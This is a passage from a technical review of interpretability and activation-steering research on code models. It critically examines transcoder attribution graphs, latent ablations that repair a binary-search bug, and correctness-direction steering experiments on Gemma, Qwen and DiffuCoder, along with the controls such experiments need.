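| Pass | `low` | `high` | `mid` | Element at `mid` | After `high = mid` | After `high = mid - 1` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | `high` is 0 | `high` is −1, so the loop ends and returns 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | `high` is 0 | |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | `high` is 0 | |

From the second pass on, Gemma's version changes nothing, so it never stops. On a sorted list without repeats, the function runs forever if the target is missing and smaller than the last element, and otherwise returns the right answer. It can't return a wrong index on such a list, although CodeCircuit says the bug could produce one. Searching `[1, 3]` for 1, 3 or 4 works, so a short set of tests could easily miss the bug.

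The line `high = mid` is correct in another common version of binary search, where `high` starts one place past the end of the list and the loop runs while `low < high`. Gemma's code combines parts of that version with parts of another correct one.

### Transcoders

CodeCircuit's latents come from transcoders, not SAEs. Where an SAE rebuilds its own input, a transcoder takes in the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give it the same two halves as an SAE:

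$$z_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i z_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the MLP block's input vector, $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, and the other symbols mean the same as for an SAE. Training is similar, except that it reduces the gap between the prediction and the block's real output.

The advantage is in tracing how one latent affects another. An MLP block contains many neurons, each with its own non-linear response, so the effect of an SAE latent before the block on one after it changes with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a latent for Polish surnames. An intervention on one text might show that a later latent depends on the Polish latent, but not whether English surnames also activate the later latent, or whether the Polish latent is sometimes active when the later one isn't.

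With transcoders, the contribution of latent $i$ to a latent $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, is

$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot w_j)$$

The second factor is fixed after training, and only the activation depends on the text. If latent $i$ has an activation of 4 and the second factor is 0.5, latent $i$ adds 2 to the input of latent $j$, and setting latent $i$ to zero removes that 2.

### The attribution graph

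An attribution graph collects these contributions for one prompt and one predicted token. CodeCircuit built its graphs with *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library based on the method in Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025).

The graph has a node for each token of the prompt, each latent active at a given position, and each likely next token. It also has error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoders failed to predict. An edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight

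$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. This extends the previous formula to contributions that attention heads carry from one token to another. To keep those contributions linear, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights at the values they had on this prompt.

A latent can also act through intermediate latents. To estimate its total influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge weight, scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, multiply the weights along each path to the output, and add up the paths. If a latent supplies half the input of a second latent, which supplies 40 per cent of the input to the output token, the first latent has an influence of 0.2 through that path. The calculation drops the signs, so a latent with a large influence may either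 promote the token or oppose it. An experimenter choosing which latent to switch off therefore has to check the signed edges.

The result is an estimate, and Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses to test with interventions. Across pairs of latents, they found a rank correlation of 0.72 between estimated influence and the measured effect of an ablation. That figure comes from cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to every later MLP block. CodeCircuit used simpler per-layer transcoders, with a separate one for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues also scored how fully latents, rather than error nodes, account for the output. On one example prompt, the score was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with per-layer ones.

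### The repair

CodeCircuit flagged `high = mid` as anomalous. Its developers then traced the error through the attribution graph to one latent in Gemma's middle layers. They interpret the latent as a "greedy matching" heuristic that overrode the careful arithmetic the loop needs. When they set this latent to zero and generated the program again, Gemma wrote `high = mid - 1` and finished the function correctly.

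They also report repairing programs by amplifying latents that were too weakly active. They associate these latents with variable binding, which is keeping track of what each variable refers to. They do not state how many programs they repaired this way, show any of them, or say how strongly they amplified the latents.

The experiment follows one on arithmetic by Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the expression `(7*((5+9)+7))`. The model correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the remaining 7, and got 105. The computational graph contained a strongly active latent in the last layer, number 91814, that they associated with multiplication. When they set that latent to zero, the model added 7 to 14, multiplied the result by 7 and got the correct answer, 147.

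In a second case, the model had to negate 41 but subtracted it from −1 and got −42. Amplifying a multiplication latent made it multiply 41 by −1 instead. Zhao and colleagues call this work exploratory and "not a general-purpose solution".

### One decision instead of correctness in general

The latent in the binary search has a different job from the success-linked latent 11225 that Tahimic and Cheng added to Gemma:

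| | Latent 11225 | "Greedy matching" latent |
|---|---|---|
| Why the researchers chose it | Active more often before programs that passed | Estimated to have caused one faulty line |
| Change | Add 29 times its direction | Set it to zero |
| Intended effect | Better programs on any task | A different ending to one line |
| Tested on | 388 tasks | One program |
| Result | 11 programs repaired, 17 broken | One program repaired, no others reported |

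A latent can improve code in general only if very different mistakes have something in common inside the model. An off-by-one error in a search and a misread task description may have nothing in common. If so, no single direction would repair both. Tracing one mistake does not require this assumption. The latent need not be linked to correctness at all, and it might be useful on another program.

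The graph is also better evidence for choosing this latent than a separation score, because it accounts for the latent's decoder direction and what later layers do with it. In Claude 3 Sonnet, estimates of this kind predicted ablation effects better.

Each bug needs its own investigation. Somebody has to know which line is wrong, build a graph for it and interpret the latents. Adding `- 1` by hand would be quicker, so the method is more interesting for explaining mistakes than for fixing them.

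### How far one repaired program goes

The narrowest claim, that this latent's activity was necessary for the bug on this occasion, is well supported if Gemma always picked the most likely next token. A repeat run without the ablation would then have reproduced the bug. The ablation is also a gentler change than a large steering push.

But the repair changes very little of what Gemma writes. After `high = mid`, Gemma either starts a new line or continues with `- 1`. Both are common in real code, so their probabilities may have been nearly equal. If so, an unrelated disturbance could have changed which one Gemma wrote, as may have happened in the 15 programs that Tahimic and Cheng repaired by removing their control latent. CodeCircuit doesn't report the two probabilities, a comparison with random latents, or how many latents or programs were tried before this repair worked.

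The probabilities would have been easy to obtain. Hanna and colleagues' library lets users trace a graph from the difference between two tokens' scores. A graph for the difference between the minus sign and the line break would have ranked latents by their contribution to this decision.

The label "greedy matching" has less support than the repair. CodeCircuit does not give the latent's number or show other texts on which it is active, so readers cannot check the label. Such labels are easy to get wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues tested addition latents on every pair of two-digit numbers, they found that they had mislabelled several by relying on example texts alone. One that they had labelled "the sum ends in 5" was active only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Zhao and colleagues' label is easier to test, because switching off a multiplication latent should make the model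 less likely to multiply next, and it did. It is hard to predict what switching off a "greedy matching" latent should do to any other program.

The graph also records what information reached the current token but not why the attention heads retrieved it, because it treats the attention weights as fixed. This matters here because whether `high = mid` is right depends on the loop condition several lines earlier, which the model has to retrieve through attention. Ameisen and colleagues give an example of this limitation, using a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Their graph traced the answer "B" to a latent that is active on the correct option, but it did not explain how the model identified the correct option. If Gemma's mistake was a failure to attend to `low <= high`, the graph would probably miss it, and the latent that its developers found might be a later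 step.

The other version of binary search, which loops while `low < high` and correctly sets `high = mid`, would be a good test. If the latent makes Gemma ignore the loop condition, switching it off should not change this program. If the latent makes Gemma more likely to end the line after `mid`, switching it off could make Gemma write `high = mid - 1` here too, introducing a new bug. With `[1, 3]` and a target of 2, the altered program would return 0 instead of 1. A second test would be to switch off the latent on other prompts that produce the original bug. This is far from certain to fix them, because latents can be very specific. When Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", they found no latent that was active on all twelve.

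### What the error classifier adds

CodeCircuit's main result is a classifier that uses a line's attribution graph to predict whether the line is faulty. On Python, it has an AUROC of 79.89, where guessing gives 50. Methods based on the model's output probabilities or the path of its internal states score between 49 and 52.

This supports the claim that the graphs of faulty and correct lines differ on average. It doesn't directly support the claim about the latent, because the classifier's inputs don't identify which latents are active. They are summaries, such as the number of active latents, their mean and maximum activation, the density of the graph and the uncertainty of the next token. Zhao and colleagues, whose classifier uses similar inputs, list this lack of detail as a limitation. The classifier can flag a suspicious line, but a person has to choose the latent, and that choice could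 be wrong even if the classifier's AUROC were perfect.

Even as an alarm, the classifier is imprecise. To catch 95 per cent of the faulty Python lines, it has to flag about 78 per cent of the correct ones. In CodeCircuit's Python data, where 18.4 per cent of the examples are faulty, about 22 per cent of the flagged lines would be faulty, which is hardly better than picking lines at random.

Part of the AUROC may also reflect a line's position in the program. GPT-4o assigned the labels, with instructions to mark every line after the first faulty one as faulty too. In the binary search, the final `return low` would count as faulty after `high = mid` and as correct after `high = mid - 1`. Later lines are therefore more likely to be labelled faulty. They also come after more text, and Hanna and colleagues note that the number of active latents grows in proportion to the length of the input, so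 a classifier that only counted latents could do better than chance. The AUROC rises from about 80 to nearly 92 as programs get longer. CodeCircuit takes this as a sign that the method copes well with complexity, but position would also become a better clue in longer programs. A classifier given only the line number would show how much of the score position explains.

Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by discarding every step after the first mistake. They also had people check a sample of their AI judge's labels, and the people agreed with the judge on 84.1 per cent of the steps. Most disagreements were about steps that followed an earlier error, the same kind of steps that CodeCircuit's rule labels automatically.

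The classifier also transfers poorly between languages. CodeCircuit uses the same tasks translated into Java and C++, so a signal of faulty logic should largely carry over. Classifiers trained on one language and tested on another scored AUROCs of 53 to 62. CodeCircuit interprets these results as evidence of universal signs of error because they beat a baseline that uses only the model's confidence. But 53 is close to guessing, and most of what the classifier learns seems to be specific to one language. If the greedy matching latent reflects a general habit of reasoning, switching it off should also repair the same binary search in Java and C++. A successful repair there would be better evidence for the label than any AUROC.

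## Steering code correctness with directions found without a dictionary

Tahimic and Cheng's steering and CodeCircuit's repair both used latents from a dictionary. If a dictionary has no good latent for correct code, steering with its latents will fail even when the model represents correctness clearly. An experimenter can check for this by leaving the dictionary out. They record the model's activations on passing and failing programs, average each group, and subtract:

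$$v = \bar{x}^{\,\text{pass}} - \bar{x}^{\,\text{fail}}$$

This vector is the difference-of-means direction. The experimenter adds a multiple of it to the residual stream, just as they would with a latent's decoder direction.

Writing each activation as its SAE reconstruction plus the error shows how $v$ relates to the latents. The decoder's constant cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

$$v = \sum_i \left(\bar{f}_i^{\,\text{pass}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{fail}}\right) d_i + \left(\bar{e}^{\,\text{pass}} - \bar{e}^{\,\text{fail}}\right)$$

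A single latent supplies one term of this sum. The whole vector $v$ also includes every other latent whose average activation differs between the groups, and anything the dictionary fails to reconstruct. So if steering with $v$ makes a model write better code and steering with individual latents doesn't, the problem is probably the dictionary or how the experimenters searched it. If $v$ doesn't improve the code either, a better dictionary is less likely to help.

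The vector also reflects differences unrelated to correctness. If most passing programs come from easy tasks, $v$ will partly point from hard tasks towards easy ones, and adding it won't make a hard task easier. Comparing passing and failing attempts at the same task avoids this problem.

The method can change what code models write. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (Rahman, Guha and Menon, 2026) used it to push three models towards a chosen programming language or library, often successfully even with prompts for the opposite choice. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) notes, however, that the effects vary a lot between behaviours and are sometimes the reverse of what the experimenter wanted. Two experiments on code correctness gave conflicting results.

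### Gains on Qwen2.5-Coder

The favourable result comes from *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering*, presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The study extracted a correctness direction from two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models and tested it on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests per task. Adding the direction raised pass@1 by up to 15.6 per cent in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 11.0 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter model. Subtracting it lowered pass@1 by up to 12.9 and 11.7 per cent, respectively. The abstract concludes that correctness lies along a single axis that the model uses.

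A gain in pass@1 is better evidence than a correction rate because pass@1 also reflects the programs that steering breaks. In Gemma 2, steering broke more programs than it repaired.

The abstract doesn't give the models' scores without steering, and its percentages could be percentage points or relative changes. If the smaller model passed 60 per cent of the tasks without steering, a 15.6-point gain would raise that to 75.6 per cent, while a 15.6 per cent relative gain would raise it to 69.4 per cent.

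"As much as" also means that these are the best results over several settings, and the best of many noisy results tends to look good. A rough calculation suggests that luck alone does not explain the gains. Suppose a vector unrelated to correctness changes the result on 60 of 380 tasks, and each change is equally likely to be a repair or a breakage. The score would typically move about 2 points in either direction, and the best of 50 such vectors would gain 4 to 5 points. A gain of 15.6 points is far larger than that. A relative gain of 11.0 per cent from the same starting score would be 6.6 points, which is much closer to what luck could produce.

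Even if a gain is too large to be due to chance, some of it may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning about code, as it did with Gan and Isola's random weight changes. For example, a direction that stopped Qwen from adding stray text after a function would raise pass@1.

A student project on the same 7-billion-parameter model reported a gain that may not have come from steering. In *Automatic Program Repair Through Activation Steering*, Mupparaju (2025) reported that a difference-of-means vector raised the model's score on 160 tasks from HumanEval, another Python benchmark, from 63 to 70 per cent. But the project ran the unsteered model again for every setting, and those runs scored between 58 and 72 per cent, so the best unsteered run beat the best steered one. The steered scores hardly varied, and at the lowest strength six of the seven choices of layers gave exactly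 68.75 per cent. We would see this pattern if the unsteered runs sampled tokens at random while the steered runs always took the most likely token, in which case the vector might have had almost no effect.

### Losses on DiffuCoder

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (September 2026) steered DiffuCoder-7B, a diffusion model that starts from a program made entirely of placeholders, called masks, and fills in and revises positions over a series of steps. The study built its direction from repeated attempts at the same tasks, using only tasks with at least one passing and one failing attempt. In the later experiments, it also subtracted each task's average activation first, so the resulting direction could not simply separate easy tasks from hard ones.

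| Steering | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.433 |
| Random directions (average of ten) | 0.429 |
| Towards passing | 0.388 |
| Towards failing | 0.298 |

The random directions had the same length as the correctness direction, which makes them a better control than the layer 1 latent in the Gemma experiments. Steering with them did almost no harm, so the losses in the last two rows are not just caused by the size of the change. DiffuCoder is sensitive to the correctness direction in particular, but moving along it either way makes the code worse.

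Style alone can't explain how the direction separates passing programs from failing ones. The study tested this with mutants, which are programs altered by one small edit, such as replacing "less than" with "at most". All of the mutants compiled, and the passing and failing ones contained the same kinds of edit. The direction still tended to rank passing mutants above failing ones, with an AUC of 0.670 on 392 mutants from MBPP+ and 0.692 on 334 from an extended HumanEval. The test shows only that the direction responds to bugs in finished code, not that it affects how the model writes code.

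The direction may also mostly reflect confidence. On DiffuCoder's own attempts it had an AUC of 0.842, but a simple measure of the model's certainty about each token reached 0.838. The study found a similar pattern in a Qwen2.5-Coder model, which it did not steer. On that model's MBPP+ attempts, the direction scored 0.677 and the probability the model gave its own program scored 0.703. These results fit poorly with the ICML abstract, which describes token probabilities as largely disconnected from correctness. Ribeiro and colleagues report a result closer to the abstract, in which their direction could pick out the correct program where output probability could not.

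A follow-up on 30 tasks compared eleven conditions. At layer 18 and at every one of the 32 steps, it added a vector 40 per cent as long as the average residual stream vector. The study counted how many programs compiled and how many passed, and subtraction gives the number that compiled but failed:

| Intervention | Pass | Compile but fail | Do not compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 11 | 4 |
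| Towards passing | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Towards failing | 5 | 11 | 14 |
| Towards passing, masked positions only | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Towards failing, masked positions only | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Random direction, added | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Random direction, subtracted | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Learned direction, added | 5 | 4 | 21 |
| Learned direction, subtracted | 15 | 12 | 3 |

Steering towards failure reduced the number of passing programs by 10 and increased the number that did not compile by 10. The number that compiled but gave wrong results stayed at 11, though a direction that controlled correctness should have increased it. Some programs may have moved between categories in ways the totals don't show, but the totals give no evidence that the model made more ordinary mistakes. The losses on Qwen2.5-Coder, which the ICML study counts as half of its case for two-way control, need the same breakdown.

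The learned direction was meant to improve on a difference of means. Training started from the correctness direction and adjusted it, with the model's weights fixed, to make the tokens of reference solutions more likely. The result was nearly perpendicular to the correctness direction, and adding it left 21 of 30 programs unable to compile. Training used only eight reference solutions and 25 steps, so the direction may have overfit to those eight programs.

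The study acknowledges that it used different sets of tasks in different experiments, chose the best layer using the same scores it then reported, and did not consistently record model and dataset versions. It also reports errors in its uncertainty estimates and does not claim statistical significance. With only 30 tasks, the experiment could easily miss a gain of a few points. A gain of 15.6 points would mean nearly five more programs passing, so the observed loss of one makes a gain of that size unlikely, at least at this steering strength.

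### What might explain the gap

The most obvious difference is that Qwen generates one token at a time, while DiffuCoder is steered at all positions 32 times, which could let small errors accumulate. This difference can't be the full explanation, because Gemma 2 also generates one token at a time and its success latent did not raise the pass rate.

The strength of the push could matter more, because the 40 per cent push may be far larger than the natural gap between passing and failing attempts. If that gap were 5 per cent of the stream's length, the push would be eight times as large. A smaller push might have helped, or at least done less damage. Pushes of this size were usually harmless along random directions, but they could still do harm along a direction that later layers use.

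The ICML abstract suggests another explanation. It reports that a direction which separates passing from failing programs may still be useless for steering unless the correctness axis is also geometrically coherent. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) studies several related measures, including how well individual examples align with the steering vector. For pairs of passing and failing examples, a simple version is

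$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \cos\left(x_k^{\text{pass}} - x_k^{\text{fail}},\; v\right)$$

$C$ is 1 if every failing attempt differs from its passing counterpart in the same way, and close to 0 if the differences point in many directions. A probe may still separate passing and failing attempts well when $C$ is close to 0. Qwen's correctness axis could be more coherent than DiffuCoder's.

The quickest way to settle the disagreement would be to steer Qwen2.5-Coder with the DiffuCoder study's direction, compare the result with ten random directions of the same length, and report compilation separately. A gain that remained after these controls would mean that the models differ. For a sense of scale, *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates* (2025) steered a Qwen2.5-Coder model away from security vulnerabilities only when probes detected a risk, and the model's HumanEval score rose by 2.1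 per cent.

### One verdict for many bugs

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* suggests that a general verdict on correctness "may be too coarse to repair code". Programs with the same "fail" label can need different edits, such as changing a boundary condition, adding a missing update, or replacing the algorithm.

A direction could then be good for prediction but bad for repair. Suppose that two bugs occur in a model with a two-dimensional stream, and that repairing the first requires a shift of $(1, 5)$ and the second a shift of $(1, -5)$. The average shift is $(1, 0)$. The first coordinate separates passing from failing attempts for both bugs, so a probe along $(1, 0)$ predicts failure perfectly. But adding $(1, 0)$ to a failing attempt supplies only a small part of either repair, and $C$ is about 0.2.

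If this explanation is right, a more detailed label should help. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, tried one in a tiny model with 3 million parameters, trained on a number puzzle. The model has to combine six numbers to reach a target, and it can undo a move when it gets stuck. For example, with 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, the model can multiply 10 by 50 and then subtract 75, but multiplying 6 by 75 leads to a dead end.

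They labelled the final answer and also labelled each step by whether the target was still reachable. Probes for the final answer reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the model's working, but steering gave no consistent gain. On 256 test puzzles, a difference-of-means vector fixed 5 wrong answers and broke 4 correct ones, while a probe's direction applied to all 22 attention heads fixed 3 and broke 7. A vector optimised directly to make correct answers more likely fixed 5 and broke 3.

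This result shows that a well-timed label is not enough for steering to work. The label "the target is now out of reach" indicates only that the attempt has failed and doesn't identify which numbers to combine, so the experiment leaves open whether a direction for a particular kind of mistake would do better. The experiment also suggests that geometric coherence is not enough, because steering at attention heads failed even though the directions there were the most stable from one token to the next.

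Liu found separate directions for three kinds of failure on medical questions. Liu combined them with a general correctness direction and steered within a space of up to five dimensions, but this did not close the gap between detecting the errors and correcting them. So splitting "fail" into a few categories may not be enough, particularly if the categories describe how a model failed and not what it should have done.

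Another possibility is that the direction affects how the model judges code but has little effect on how it writes code. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) examines how models answer when asked whether code is correct. It copies part of the internal state from one program's run into another's and checks whether the yes-or-no answer changes accordingly. The paper notes that success shows this part of the state controls the answer, but doesn't show that the answer predicts correctness well. If steering changes only the model's judgment, the model might call its buggy code correct more often but still write the bug.

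### Correcting the types of variables

Steering works much better on type prediction, a narrower task. Python and TypeScript let programmers state what kind of value a variable holds, such as a dictionary (`dict`) or a whole number (`int`). In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) began with programs where a model filled in a missing type correctly, then renamed variables and types or deleted other type labels until the model got it wrong. None of these edits changes what the program does. In one case, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` made a model predict `Repository` instead of `dict`.

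The steering vector is the average difference between the activations on the original and edited programs, measured just before the missing type. Adding it to five adjacent middle layers corrected 50 to 60 per cent of the TypeScript errors, depending on which of the five models was used (one was Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B). When the edits only renamed types, the vector corrected up to 80 per cent. Vectors from one language also worked in the other. Including worked examples in the prompt barely helped.

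The vector could not have worked by favouring one popular answer, because no type is the right answer to more than four of the 100 tasks in each test set. A vector that only made `int` more likely would correct at most 4 per cent of them. One direction can therefore repair errors that need many different answers, which is evidence against the simplest form of the coarse-verdict explanation.

These errors share a cause. The model could find the right type until an edit removed a helpful name or label, and the vector seems to undo the average effect of such edits. The model then works out each answer from the program. Failing programs on a benchmark have no such common cause. The model may have misread the task, chosen a bad algorithm or never learnt the library it needs, and a vector can't supply knowledge the model lacks. The explanation is stronger if it concerns mixed causes instead of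 mixed edits. It would then predict that a correctness direction works best on tasks the model usually solves but fails after a harmless change to the wording. This could be tested on MBPP+.

The success rates of 50 to 60 per cent come from favourable conditions. The model got every test task wrong before steering, so the tests couldn't show how often steering spoils a right answer. Lucchetti and Guha also stopped editing each program as soon as the model's answer became wrong, so a modest push is probably enough to restore the right answer in many of the tasks. The direction of the push still matters. In their overview *Steering*, Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii (2024) report that the vector did better than a random one in an earlier version of the study.

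### Finding a wrong sign and failing to change it

The other specific error is a single wrong plus or minus sign in a long calculation. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B calculated every product correctly for a 4×4 determinant, a number computed from a grid of numbers, but wrote one minus where it needed a plus, so it answered 323 instead of 83. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) collected such errors from five models on determinants and on integration by parts, a calculus method that also introduces minus signs. In all five, the choice of sign formed mostly in the last quarter of the network.

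They then subtracted a direction for the minus sign at the point where the error occurred. In Llama-3.3-70B this changed 13 of 14 wrong minuses in integration by parts to pluses. In Qwen, Gemma and Mistral-Small it changed between 24 and 70 per cent, depending on the model and task. Random directions had no effect. In Phi-4, subtracting the minus-sign direction changed almost nothing, although the choice of sign was just as easy to locate.

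Agarwal and colleagues trace the difference to how Phi-4 writes the sign. About 15 layers contribute to it instead of a few, and the typical gap between the two signs' scores is 17.8 logits, or odds of more than 50 million to one. Steering that is only strong enough to change a close decision will not change this one. Finding where a model makes a mistake therefore doesn't show how strongly the model favors it. The same could be true of bugs in code. CodeCircuit's repair of `high = mid` may have worked because the alternatives were nearly tied, and the same method could fail on a bug that the model writes with high confidence.

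Even in Llama, the direction does not distinguish right from wrong. It turns minus into plus, so steering with it also changed correct minuses but left all 72 correct pluses alone. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* raises the same problem for fixed correction vectors in general, which disturb correct steps as readily as faulty ones. A direction for a specific edit does not depend on a broad judgment of correctness, but the experimenter has to find each error first.

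The sign tests are also narrower than a test of whole answers. Agarwal and colleagues replayed each model's written solution and checked only whether the one sign changed. They did not let the model continue from the new sign to see whether it reached the right result.

*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* built a separate correctness direction for each of five kinds of security task. These directions are more specific than a universal correctness direction but more general than one for a single token. Each was built from about 400 pairs of correct and incorrect programs. Both programs in a pair were free of detected vulnerabilities, so that the direction would not just capture the difference between safe and unsafe code. The paper added each direction at the attention heads whose removal most affected the model's preference for correct code, and added a safety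 direction at another set of heads.

Together, the two directions cut vulnerabilities by an average of 26.9 per cent and raised correctness by 7.5 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In tests of the safety direction alone, choosing heads by their causal effect reduced vulnerabilities by 14.6 per cent more than choosing them with probes. The DiffuCoder study chose its layer by how well the direction could be read there, so that layer may have been a poor place to steer.

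However, on tasks prone to cross-site scripting, where an attacker plants code in a web page, the share of correct programs fell from 90.2 per cent without steering to 82.3 per cent with double steering. GPT-4.1 judged most of the correctness by reading the programs, as tests were available for only three of the five kinds of task. Because the safety direction was active at the same time, the 7.5 per cent does not measure the effect of the correctness direction alone.

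## What a steering experiment must rule out

A steered model may repair a program or invent an error message for reasons other than the latent's link with errors. Steering strongly in almost any direction changes what a model writes, and a latent may do something different from what its label suggests. Most of the evidence on these alternatives comes from experiments on other subjects, such as recipes and coffee, but the same checks would work on code.

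### A push in any direction

At a strength of 287, even Tahimic and Cheng's control latent made Gemma output nonsense, so the size of a change can matter more than its direction. The usual control is to steer in random directions, moving the residual stream the same distance each time. That distance is easy to get wrong when an experiment changes several latents at once.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had this problem with the three latents in Qwen3-1.7B whose joint suppression filled recipes with placeholder words. They added −500 times each latent's direction. The directions have length 1 and are not quite perpendicular (the cosines between pairs are −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11), so the length of their sum is

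$$\sqrt{3 + 2(-0.02 + 0.24 + 0.11)} \approx 1.91$$

The joint push was therefore about 955 units long, nearly twice as long as the push from one latent at −500. A fair comparison is one latent, or one random direction, at −1000. The joint push and these two alternatives each make the stream vector 1.50 to 1.58 times as long and turn it by about 50 degrees.

| Change to the stream | Outputs with placeholder text | Outputs with loops or almost no text | Variety of words (unsteered = 1) |
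|---|---|---|---|
| Three latents at −500 | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| One of the three at −1000 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions at −1000 | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |

The placeholder text depends on the steering direction, unlike the loops and the loss of word variety. Random directions produced loops at least as often as the latents did, and they cut the variety of words by a third. The placeholder detector was likely to find more matches in the joint outputs because it also matches codes such as "Vc. 100+", which resemble the codes in those outputs.

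The other two models give better evidence because their comparison uses the general test for loops. In Gemma-2-2B, amplifying three latents damaged 58.3 per cent of outputs on unrelated tasks, while random directions of the same length damaged 1.7 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing three latents damaged 20.8 per cent, while random directions damaged none.

Steering along a random direction can therefore do harm too, so an experimenter needs to compare the latent with random directions on every outcome. For code, the outcomes are how many programs steering repairs, how many it breaks and how many no longer compile.

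### Effects that change with strength

A result at one strength can suggest the wrong role for a latent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen labelled one Qwen latent "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on answers in which the model denied having thoughts or emotions. They then asked Qwen eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", 12 times each at five strengths:

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
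|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Disclaimers became less common at both −500 and +500, so an experimenter who tried only −500 would accept the latent's label, while one who tried only +500 would conclude that the latent prevents disclaimers. At +500, Qwen instead wrote like a contemplative philosopher, with lines such as "I am deep in contemplation and introspection".

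Some of this change is the model starting to break down. The loop test flagged no answers at +500, but word variety was less than half its usual level. Only 12 of the 96 answers had normal variety and no repeated phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A second latent, labelled "metaphysical questions", also seemed to reverse its effect at +1000, but 88.9 per cent of those outputs were loops or jumbled words.

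Gemma-2-2B gives a cleaner example. Steering a similar latent at −200 reduced disclaimers from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent and raised the share of answers written as "we" from 5.6 to 100 per cent. The variety of words hardly changed. It is unclear how common such reversals are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen latents with a rule fixed in advance. The rule flagged one latent, which they rejected after reading the outputs, and missed the self-disclaimer latent.

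The equivalent for code is a curve showing how many programs pass, run but give wrong answers, or fail to run at each steering strength. Tahimic and Cheng tried many strengths while tuning but give test results for only one per latent. A curve for latent 2853 would show whether Gemma wrote plausible but faulty programs at strengths too low to make it repeat the digit 8.

### Other latents that take over

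Backup latents can hide the effect of ablating a single latent. Ablating several latents together can expose the backups, but this larger intervention needs its own controls.

The three Qwen latents look like substitutes for one another, but part of their joint effect could come from the longer steering vector. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen made the lengths equal, placeholder text was still about nine times as common under joint suppression, though this result rests on eight outputs in total. In Llama, the extra length could account for the whole joint effect, because one latent at the matched strength damaged 12.5 per cent of outputs and three together damaged 20.8 per cent, a difference of two outputs in samples of 24.

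They also tested whether any three latents would have the same effect. They chose five other sets of three that were active on ordinary tasks such as recipes and had almost the same combined length. None of the 360 outputs contained placeholder text, but between 8.3 and 54.2 per cent had loops or almost no text, depending on the set. The placeholder text was therefore specific to the original three latents, although steering with other latents also damaged the output.

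An experimenter could use Anthropic's buggy Python session to test whether latents are redundant. They could find the ten latents with the highest attribution for `Traceback` over `3`, set each to zero separately, and then set all ten to zero together. If Claude still printed the `NameError` after each separate ablation but not after the joint one, the latents would be redundant. Zeroing ten equally active latents with low attribution would show how much damage comes from removing any ten.

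### Labels that describe the input

People usually label a latent from the texts on which it is active, and Tahimic and Cheng chose theirs in a similar way. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether a latent that detects a concept well also steers well. They took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma 2 latents and measured how well different methods could detect each concept in text and make a chat model write about it. Another language model scored the steered text from 0 to 2.

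| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Latent with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Choosing the latent that best detected the concept greatly improved detection but not steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. These results are evidence against choosing a steering latent by its separation score.

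*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov) gives each latent an input score for how well it captures patterns in the model's input, and an output score for how clearly it affects the model's output. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen note in their summary of the work that few latents score well on both. *Steering LLMs?* used output scores to filter latents for steering and found only a modest improvement over the same procedure without them.

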